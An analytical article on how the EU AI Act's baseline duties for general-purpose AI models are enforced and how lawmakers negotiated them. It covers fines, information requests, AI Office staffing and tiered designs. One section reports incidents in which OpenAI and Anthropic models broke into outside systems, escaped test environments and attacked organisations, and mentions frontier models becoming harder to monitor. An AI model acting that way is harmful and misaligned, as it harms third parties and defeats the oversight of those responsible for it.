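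Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. For example, if a company released an image generator in the EU in early 2026 and has not published a training-data summary, the Commission could ask for the list of domains the company scraped, or for the records behind that list. This power is probably the most useful one for enforcing the baseline duties, because most of them consist of producing documents.

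Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself to assess compliance, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk tier to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as API access, when it evaluates the model. The Commission can also have the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can appoint outside experts after checking whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, or have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months.

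This power is of limited use against the image company. Tests of a finished model can show whether the provider has described the model's abilities and limitations accurately, but they reveal little about where the training data came from. To check a summary of that data, the AI Office would need the provider's data records, which it can request under Article 91.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, so it could order the image company to publish the summary. It can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns. At its most severe, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures must be "necessary and appropriate", and ordering a withdrawal over a late document would be hard to justify unless the company had repeatedly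 refused to publish it.

Providers of models with systemic risk can also end a case by offering commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. Article 93 does not offer this option to providers of models without systemic risk, but they need it less because they can usually settle a dispute over missing documents by supplying them.

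### How large can a fine be?

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties. The maximum is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum only for providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
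|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million | 75 percent |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5 percent |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3 percent |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3 percent |

The ceiling is therefore highest relative to turnover for the smallest companies. Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, caps fines on small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule. Article 101 does require fines to be proportionate and to reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a €15 million fine on a company with a turnover of €20 million is very unlikely. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

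Refusing to answer a request, giving misleading information or denying access to a model can also lead to a fine. Article 101(1) applies the 3 percent ceiling to these breaches too, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access.

The Commission does not have to use the powers in order, so it could fine the image company for having no summary without first evaluating the model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can then ask to see the Commission's file, but normally only the company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the confidential parts. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

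### The first requests

The AI Office had trouble getting information before its powers began. According to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, an official complained in March that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including in the training-data summary, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Drawing on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions.

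The Commission sent one set of questions, about security, to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

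The other set of requests, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. The Commission chose developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name them, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies receiving requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

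Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office's "Simple request for information" is less simple than its title suggests. He infers that the Office expects providers to have already classified their models, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative.

The title suggests a cautious first step. Under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, a company must reply to a formal decision but may ignore a "simple request", as long as any answer it does give is not misleading. Article 91 does not make this distinction for models, and Euractiv reports that companies are legally required to answer. But if a company stays silent, the Commission would apparently send a second request before fining it.

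### What has happened since?

The later publicly known steps concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic also reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman told journalists on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

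By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the incidents, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

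On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings, possibly that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The case could be difficult to win, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act even covers models that escape from a test environment. Sources quoted by Bloomberg suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. Such a case would rest on the safety duties in Article 55, so it would clarify little about the baseline obligations.

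The Commission has not announced what the 30 or more companies replied about copyright. By early December, it had not announced any fines against model providers, and no court challenge to the requests was publicly known.

Four months without a fine is not unusual for the Commission. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the rules taking effect for very large platforms. It imposed no fines in the first year, but Christoph argues that its visible activity made platforms take the rules more seriously. The August requests may have had a similar effect on model providers. The AI Accountability Lab's count of published summaries has roughly doubled since early August, but providers may have published some of the new ones because enforcement had begun, not because of the requests, and the researchers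 may also have found summaries they had missed earlier.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen cited in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The rest of the office works on research funding, innovation policy and the rules for AI systems, as well as the model rules.

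Christoph considers the office significantly under-resourced. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its estimate is not neutral, but the present safety unit is far smaller than 160 people.

The Omnibus has added to the AI Office's workload by giving it exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in products covered by EU safety law, systems for critical infrastructure and some systems used by police, banks and courts.

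For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU and examine the company's records. If the company has broken the rules, the Office can also recover its enforcement costs. If a national authority asks the Office to act against such a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will. The Act sets no similar deadline for a complaint about a model, so the Office has a reason to deal with systems first when it is busy.

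The new Article 64(3) requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The number of people the Office can hire therefore still depends on the EU's annual budget.

The office also brings in outside expertise, much of it for advanced models. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including one contract for evaluating AI agents. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to support model testing and other work.

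### Who can report a breach?

Providers of ordinary models do not have to register them, so the AI Office relies partly on other people to find breaches. The European Commission opened three reporting channels when enforcement began.

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
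| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models | Breaches by the model's provider |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with providers of models or AI systems | Possible breaches of the Act |

The recruitment firm can use the second channel if a developer withholds documentation. If its complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the firm comment before deciding to close them without a fine. An engineer who knows that a developer's summary is false can use the third channel.

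None of the three suits the photographer. If the developer of an image generator also sells it as an app, she could complain that the app does not mark its pictures as synthetic, because that duty applies to AI systems. But the training-data summary is a duty of the model's provider, and the complaint tool does not cover models. She can still write to the AI Office or complain to a provider that has signed the Code, but the Act gives her no formal right to complain about the summary, which is the only document it requires providers to publish for people like her.

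### Can the AI Office police the baseline as well?

Some breaches of the baseline are easy to find. The AI Accountability Lab, a small academic group, has already listed dozens of models that appear to lack a training-data summary. The AI Office could do the same with a few staff who have no expertise in dangerous capabilities. In its August requests, it contacted more than 30 companies about copyright while questioning some of the leading developers about security, which suggests that it can pursue missing summaries while it investigates frontier models.

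Checking whether documents are true is much harder. A summary can omit a dataset, and a technical file can understate training compute, without any visible sign. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify their claims, including those about compute. Understating compute could also keep a model out of the systemic-risk tier, so checking the baseline documents would help the AI Office enforce the safety duties.

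The AI Office will probably verify few of these documents while incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic occupy its technical staff, so large providers may save money by withholding information. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company with a turnover of €10 billion expects publishing a full list of scraped domains to cost it €50 million in lawsuits. If it expected the maximum fine of €300 million for withholding the list, it would still save money by doing so as long as it thought the chance of that fine was below one in six. With a more realistic fine of €100 million, withholding would save money at any chance below one in two.

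The calculation leaves out legal costs, damage to the company's reputation and the likelihood that the Commission would order it to publish the list anyway. But it shows why a high maximum fine may achieve little if companies do not expect the Commission to check. A few well-chosen audits of ordinary providers' documents, with published results, could lead more companies to expect checks, at much lower cost than examining every file.

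## How did lawmakers arrive at one baseline?

Lawmakers considered several other designs before they chose documentation for every general-purpose model and safety duties for only a few. Between 2021 and 2023 they disagreed about whether the law should regulate models or only the products that companies build with them, and then about which models needed more than documentation. Three institutions had to agree: the European Commission, which proposes EU laws; the European Parliament; and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments and whose presidency rotates between countries every six months.

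### The Commission's proposal of 2021

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Model developers appeared only in Recital 60, under which suppliers of components such as pre-trained models "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that used them.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), a legal history of the negotiations, explains that the Commission was mostly thinking of narrow models, such as those that classify images. The Commission assumed that a company building a high-risk system would get the information it needed from its suppliers. It also wanted to answer criticism that it was overregulating a young market, and estimated that high-risk uses would be at most 5 to 15 percent of all AI applications.

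The assumption was reasonable for a recruitment firm that ordered a custom CV classifier, because the firm could ask for test results in the contract. It was less reasonable for a firm that rented access to the same language model as thousands of other customers and had little power to negotiate.

### The Council's position of 2022

National governments took three presidencies to settle their position. According to Kutterer, Slovenia's presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI in November 2021, and France's then extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems used in high-risk settings. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Czech presidency then proposed applying all the high-risk requirements.

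Article 4b of the Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022, covered general-purpose AI systems that companies might use as high-risk systems or build into them. The high-risk requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act, based on a detailed impact assessment (*A new approach to regulating AI*, from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, 2022). Kutterer notes that postponing the details also avoided a clash between governments with diverging views.

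The presidency of the Council of the EU explained in a note of 28 November 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), that the Council wanted to share responsibility more fairly among the companies in the AI supply chain. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that broad rules for general-purpose systems defied "the logic of the risk-based approach", since such a system has no particular use whose risk lawmakers could assess.

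The Council's design had a large gap because, as Kutterer points out, a developer could avoid the requirements by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. The developer in the recruitment example could have avoided any further obligations by forbidding customers to score job applicants. The Council's position was also out of date almost immediately, because the Council adopted it only days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

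### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament was slower and could take ChatGPT into account. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. A new Article 28b placed duties on the provider of every foundation model, Parliament's term for roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. It made no exception for open-source models. Before release, each provider would have had to:

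- identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those it could not mitigate
- use only datasets subject to data governance, including checks for unsuitable sources and bias
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and test for them extensively
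- reduce energy use and waste, once technical standards existed
- write documentation and instructions for downstream providers
- set up a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

Parliament gave its reasons in Recital 60g. Downstream companies have no control over how a developer builds a foundation model, which creates an imbalance of power between the two. The models are complex, and their effects can be unexpected. Parliament said it was not classing foundation models as high-risk. In Recital 60h, it accepted that methods for outside audits were still immature, so developers would mostly assess their own models and involve independent experts where appropriate.

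Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* describes these duties as basic due diligence. Its example is language bias. OpenAI knew GPT-4's training data was skewed because more than 60 percent of websites are in English. Under Article 28b, a developer would have had to look for and reduce the resulting inaccuracy and discrimination, which would have helped the recruitment firm with applicants who write in a second language. The final Act only requires the developer to record its bias checks in a file the firm cannot read.

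Kutterer reports that political parties disputed the rules, and that Parliament created inconsistencies by placing them in the part of the Act on high-risk uses. The draft also did not distinguish by size. It excluded only simpler models built for a narrow set of applications, so a small developer would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

### Could developers have complied?

The day after the vote, Stanford researchers published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which estimated how far developers already met Parliament's requirements. They found 22 requirements in the draft and assessed the 12 that could be checked from public information. They scored ten developers' flagship models from 0 to 4 on each of the 12, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors scored every model independently, with substantial agreement (a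 Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the whole team settled the differences.

The highest score was 36, for BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project and Hugging Face. Tech Brew (2023) lists 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored below 12. Most developers did badly on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation. The draft required developers to explain which risks they had failed to mitigate and why, but none did. Klyman told Axios (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023) that without such disclosures "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are".

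Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless concluded that compliance was feasible. A developer that matched the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on every requirement would have earned 42 points. The researchers thought many developers could reach the high 30s or 40s through plausible changes.

The 42 points combine two different ways of releasing a model. Open developers did well on data and compute, where EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points, while closed developers did well on deployment, where PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12. A single company could not easily do both, since the developer of an open model has little control over its use after release. The researchers acknowledged leaving out a few of the most substantive requirements because they could not assess them from outside. Their study is therefore good evidence that developers could have disclosed much more in 2023, but little evidence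 of whether small developers could have met Parliament's safety duties.

The researchers recommended making transparency the first priority. They also suggested requiring reports on how people use models, perhaps only from the most influential providers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does with very large platforms. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) says their research centre worked extensively with EU legislators in the following months.

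### The Spanish presidency's three categories

By autumn, negotiators had to reconcile a Council text about systems with a Parliament text about models. Spain, which held the Council's presidency, proposed a compromise in a Council note on 17 October. The compromise divided the field into three overlapping categories.

Under the presidency's proposal, providers of all foundation models would document each model and its training, including the results of internal red teaming. They would also evaluate the model with standard tests, inform downstream providers and let them test it themselves. The presidency reasoned that companies need this transparency to build products that are safe and comply with the Act.

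Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also face independent audits and regular red teaming by outside experts vetted by the new AI Office, and would have to run a system for assessing and mitigating risk. These models had abilities beyond the state of the art, and researchers might not yet fully understand them. Because nobody could measure such abilities reliably, the presidency proposed using training compute as a proxy, with the threshold set at the level expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025.

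The third category was general-purpose systems "at scale", with at least 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. They would need outside red teaming and risk mitigation because a flaw in a widely used product affects many people, even if the underlying model is unremarkable. The presidency put the user figures in square brackets to show they were still negotiable. It also suggested paying for the AI Office's extra staff with a levy on providers in the two upper categories.

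### The French, German and Italian paper

France and Germany opposed the tiered approach, and in November they and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" (quoted in TechInformed). They argued that the risks came from how people used AI systems, and they objected to imposing untested rules on a new technology. Leading developers in both countries, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, also wanted lighter rules.

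The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish data sheets with their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would write guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that sanctions would not apply at first.

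The argument about use had some merit, but it did not resolve the problem Parliament had raised, that the recruitment firm cannot see or change what the developer did. A code without penalties would also have left the firm relying on the developer's goodwill, roughly as the Commission's 2021 proposal would have.

The paper stalled the talks. A meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

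### The December compromise

The following day, the presidency sent governments a much lighter text, which it described as containing "only very limited obligations". The new text dropped the outside red teaming, the independent audits and the downstream companies' right to test models. It let providers show compliance through codes of practice, which accommodated the three governments' idea within a binding law. It also replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", which the Commission had used in a compromise of 19 November, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

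The November draft was close to the final Act but differed in two important ways. It required every provider, not only those in the upper tier, to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods. It also set the threshold for the upper tier at 10²⁶ FLOP or 10,000 business users. Epoch AI estimates that no model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP until 2025, so no model at the time would have qualified on compute alone.

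Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. According to Kutterer, they had debated thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁶ FLOP before choosing 10²⁵. They lowered the threshold tenfold, which brought more models under the safety duties. But they also limited the duty to evaluate to models in the upper tier, which left other models with no compulsory testing.

That late move probably explains why the final Article 53 requires providers to document evaluation results but doesn't require them to run evaluations. The November draft included both requirements and also required all providers to describe their evaluation methods in detail.

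The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Who is covered | Transparency duties | Safety duties | How the line is drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | AI systems only | Model suppliers "should cooperate" | None for models | Use of the system |
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses | High-risk documentation rules, adapted later | High-risk safety rules, adapted later | Possible use, unless the provider excludes it |
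| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models, including open-source ones | Documentation, registration and, for generative models, a copyright summary | Risk mitigation, data governance, testing and cybersecurity for all | Breadth of the model's abilities, with no number |
| Spanish presidency, October 2023 | All foundation models, very capable ones, and systems at scale | Documentation, downstream information and a training-data summary | Evaluation for all; outside red teaming and risk mitigation for the upper categories | Compute for models, number of users for systems |
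| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Foundation models, through codes of conduct | Published data sheets | None in law | Use of the system |
| Final Act | All general-purpose models, with relief for open-source ones | Documentation, downstream information and a training-data summary | Only for models with systemic risk | Generality for the baseline; capability, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation for the upper tier |

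### What did each side gain and lose?

Parliament won its central demand that developers have legal duties for the model itself, whatever customers do with it. The public summary was also expanded from copyrighted training data to all training content. But most of Article 28b's duties were dropped for ordinary models, including risk mitigation, cybersecurity, quality management and registration. The duty to save energy became a duty to record energy consumption. Parliament also lost a rule that might have helped the recruitment firm by freeing small companies from unfair contract terms imposed by suppliers of components for high-risk systems.

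The three governments limited safety duties to the most advanced or influential models and got a code as the main practical way to comply. Open-source developers received an exemption that Parliament had refused them. The governments failed to keep foundation models out of binding law, and the Commission can now fine providers. But it could not do so for the first year after the duties began, which gave companies something close to the initial period without sanctions that the paper had proposed.

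The Council got only part of what it wanted. The Act dropped its plan to adapt the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, along with the Spanish category for systems at scale. The figure of 10,000 business users remains only as one criterion for designating a model. The Council had also wanted the Commission to change the compute threshold through implementing acts, which give national governments more influence, but the Act uses delegated acts. The Act did keep the Spanish presidency's basic structure, in which every provider has some duties and a few have many more.

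Kutterer sees that structure as consistent with the Act's risk-based approach and compares it to the Digital Services Act, which places general duties on all platforms and heavier ones on the largest. She questions the boundary between general-purpose and narrow models, which received little attention. A narrow model trained on biased CVs can harm applicants just as a general one can, but its developer has no duties under Article 53. A recruitment firm that builds on such a model still has to obtain the information by contract, much as the Commission expected in 2021.

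## Does one baseline suit very different models?

The compromise of December 2023 put a wide range of models under the same duties. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and one trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP are both above the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models and below the one for systemic risk. At the rate Erben and colleagues calculated, training compute would cost about $77,000 for the first and $6.9 million for the second. Yet Article 53(1), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, gives both providers the same four duties and does not mention size.

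### What already varies?

Several exceptions make the baseline less uniform than that wording suggests:

- The provider of an open-source model below the systemic-risk tier does not have to write the technical file or the downstream documentation, or appoint a representative.
- A small or medium-sized company may publish a shorter list of scraped domains, and Recital 109 calls for simpler ways for such companies to comply.
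- Any provider may adapt the technical file to the model's size and risk profile.
- A provider whose model can competently do only one task has no duties under Article 53, while one whose model is in the systemic-risk tier has safety duties as well.

The Act gives small model providers only slight relief compared with what it offers small companies elsewhere. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended several existing concessions to companies that have just outgrown the legal definition of a small business, reasoning that they face similar administrative burdens. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* mentions simplified technical documentation, and ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* adds simpler quality management and capped fines. But the simplified paperwork is for high-risk AI systems, so a start-up can get it for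 a recruitment tool but not for a language model it trained itself. The cap on fines is in Article 99, which does not cover model providers.

Small firms have complained more about the rules for products than about the rules for models. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), ACT, a trade association for app developers, recalls its members' concern that the high-risk obligations were disproportionate for small companies, and welcomes the Omnibus for easing some of them. Most app developers build on other companies' models, so the baseline gives them information and costs them little.

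### What does the baseline cost?

Two published statements give some idea of the cost of compliance, but neither measures the cost of the present duties. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that supported disclosure rules for all foundation models, expected such rules to have a "minimal marginal compliance cost", but it wrote this before lawmakers had settled the text of Article 53. Hacker cited the 1 percent estimate to argue for safety duties, and it is not an estimate of what documentation alone would cost.

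As with safety testing, fixed costs fall most heavily on small models. A provider that needed 400 hours of staff time at $100 an hour to meet the baseline would spend $40,000. Both figures are invented, but the table uses four hypothetical models to show how the burden of any fixed cost changes with the amount of compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of computing | $40,000 as a share of that cost |
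|---|---|---|---|
| University's text model, 3 billion parameters | 1.8 × 10²³ | $130,000 | 32 percent |
| Commercial image generator | 3.2 × 10²³ | $230,000 | 18 percent |
| Closed text model, 160 billion parameters | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | $6.7 million | 0.6 percent |
| Distilled text model, 7 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10²³ | $88,000 | 45 percent |

The table probably overstates the difference between large and small models, because a large company usually has more data sources to describe. Even if the provider of the 160-billion-parameter model spent ten times as much on compliance, that would be only 6 percent of its computing bill.

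Caputo (2025) argues that compute-based rules keep regulatory burdens on the big companies that can best bear them. This is true of rules aimed at the largest training runs, but the baseline threshold also covers developers with small budgets.

A company that scraped millions of websites may worry less about staff time than about the lawsuits that an honest summary of its training data could provoke. That legal risk depends on where the data came from, so a small image company could face more of it than a university with a much larger model.

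### Four models under the same rules

The university trains its model on 10 trillion tokens, releases it under the Apache 2.0 licence and sells optional support. Selling support probably makes the release commercial, so the university is a provider, but under the Commission's guidelines it keeps the open-source exemption. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The summary helps other developers who may build on the model and will want to know what it was trained on.

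The copyright policy could be harder, because it is unclear whether the university could rely on the copyright exception for scientific research when it supplies the model commercially.

The university does not have to check how its model treats people who write in a second language. The Omnibus did not require such checks, but it made them easier by allowing model providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The recruitment firm can at least download this model and test it. For the university, the burden and the benefit seem reasonably balanced.

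The image generator is made by a 60-person company that sells subscriptions. The European Commission's guidelines estimate that training one billion-parameter image model took 200,000 hours on A100 chips, or about 10²³ FLOP. This company used three times as much compute, so it must meet all four duties. The photographer has a strong interest in its training-data summary, but because the company is small, it may publish the shorter list of scraped domains. This concession removes information from the document she needs most, while the technical file, which she cannot read, stays the same. A better concession would shorten the technical file and leave the summary unchanged.

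The image generator is also unlikely to enter the higher tier through its compute. Bommasani (2023) points out in *Drawing Lines* that leading image models take far less compute than leading language models, so a threshold set for noteworthy language models probably catches no image models. Even if the generator became the most popular in Europe, the company would have no safety duties for it under Article 55 unless the Commission designated the model.

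The closed model has 20 million users in the EU, including 15,000 registered business users. Meeting the baseline costs its provider very little and benefits thousands of companies. The problem is that the provider has so few other obligations. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it reaches 10,000 registered business users, so the Commission could designate this model as posing systemic risk, but it does not have to.

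The rules are least consistent for the distilled model, because they depend on who made it and how:

- A start-up trains the model from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, many of them written by a frontier model. This takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the start-up has all four duties and must name the frontier model in its summary.
- The start-up instead fine-tunes an existing open model of the same size on 20 billion tokens of the frontier model's output. This takes 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the original model learned from 10 trillion tokens, that is 0.2 percent of the original compute, so the start-up does not become a provider. Nobody has to disclose the frontier model's contribution.
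- The frontier developer distils the model itself. The European Commission mentions distillation as a technique that makes models hard to separate, so the small model might count as a later version of the frontier model and share its safety duties. But developers need not count the compute used to train the "parent" of a distilled model, which suggests that the two can be separate models.

Three small models with similar abilities could therefore have baseline duties, no duties or full safety duties.

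### How would other designs treat these models?

The table compares the current baseline with five alternatives. It assumes that the start-up trained the distilled model from scratch and that the developer of the closed model spends $400 million a year on AI research.

| Design | University's model | Image generator | Closed model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present baseline | Copyright policy and summary | All four duties | All four duties | All four duties |
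| Exemption for small companies | Copyright policy and summary | None | All four duties | None |
| Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP | None | None | All four duties | None |
| Extra tier for widely used models | Copyright policy and summary | All four duties | All four duties and some safety duties | All four duties |
| Rules only for developers that spend over $1 billion a year | None | None | None | None |
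| Rules only for uses of AI | None | None | None | None |

The designs differ most in how they treat the image generator and the closed model. An exemption for small companies or a higher threshold would free the image company from the duties that matter to the photographer. Only a tier for widely used models would add any duties for the closed model.

### The case for one baseline

The main premise behind a single baseline is that people outside the developer need the same facts whatever the model's size. Heaton (2026), who advises British businesses on technology, makes this point from the customer's side. *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* tells small firms that the Act requires almost nothing of them directly but changes what they can ask their AI suppliers. This advice is a little too broad, because Article 53(1)(b) gives a right to information to companies that build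 a model into an AI system, but not to firms that merely use a chatbot. Still, a firm that builds on a model needs to know the model's limitations, whether the model has 3 billion parameters or 160 billion.

Critics can reply that the same fact is worth less when fewer people use it. If a model has only three business customers, each could ask the developer directly. The required disclosures may also fall short of their purpose, as Shen and colleagues argue. If a summary does not help rightsholders, requiring one from every small developer only adds costs. This is a strong argument for changing what the summary contains, but it applies equally to large and small providers.

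Another premise is that nobody can tell in advance which models will matter. A model with three customers can have 3,000 a year later, and by then some records are hard to recreate. The Act's transitional arrangements illustrate the difficulty, because they excuse gaps in the records of older models. If duties began only when a model became popular, they would often come too late for records that only the original developers could have kept. This is probably the best reason to have some duties for every model, although it is a stronger reason for keeping records than for writing them up in full before release.

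A single baseline is also simple. The European Commission wanted conditions that are easy to check, to limit the burden on the many companies that must work out whether the rules cover them. Bommasani warns that every tier brings new questions about who belongs in it and how to keep it up to date. He adds that secrecy "truly cripples" the design of tiers, because most companies did not disclose their compute, test results or number of users. On this view, the baseline produces the information lawmakers would need to replace it with something better. At present it provides only part of that information, since authorities see the technical file only on request.

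### Should small developers have fewer duties?

The argument for lighter duties for small developers depends partly on fixed costs, and the calculation above supports that part. It also depends on a weaker premise, that small developers do less harm or have less influence. Bommasani firmly rejects using company size to decide which models deserve more scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups with few employees when they built some of the world's most influential models, while a large manufacturer might train a model for a minor part of its business.

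A higher compute threshold would avoid that problem by exempting small models instead of small companies. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, no developer would have baseline duties for a model trained with less than about $700,000 of compute. But it would also exempt the image generator, the kind of model photographers most want to know about.

Lawmakers could respond by setting different thresholds for different kinds of model, as the Biden administration did in a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked. The order's threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP for most models but only 10²³ FLOP for those trained mainly on biological data. The EU could, for example, raise its threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP for text models and leave it at 10²³ for image models. The recruitment firm would then lose its right to documentation for small text models, which are often the ones it could afford to run.

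It might be better to reduce the work required of small providers than to reduce the number of providers covered. A small developer could keep its existing training records, publish the summary, answer customers' questions, and write the formal technical file only if the AI Office asked for it. This would save some of the $40,000 in the calculation without taking anything from customers or rightsholders. The AI Office would wait longer for the file, but it does not routinely read small providers' files now.

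### Would more tiers help?

Bommasani sorts possible tiers by whether they measure the developer, the resources that went into the model, its performance in tests, or its effects on society. He prefers tiers based on effects because regulators care about large models mainly for what they do in the world. His example is the Digital Services Act, which places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

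Counting a model's users is harder, because most people use it through other companies' products. Bommasani suggested counting the products that depend on the model, or their combined users. He proposed that companies registering high-risk AI systems in a public EU database should also name the models inside them. Regulators could then see that, say, 40 recruitment tools depended on one model, even if its developer had released it openly and could not track its use. Lawmakers kept the database, so they could still add this requirement easily. The resulting count would miss popular products that are not high-risk, including most general chatbots.

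Google, which would have been in any tier for large developers, opposed such ideas during the negotiations. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned against overlapping layers of strict obligations with unclear boundaries, and asked lawmakers to drop the proposed tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". The warning about complexity is fair, because a provider might have to check its compute, capabilities, licence, business customers and end users, each of which could change at a different time.

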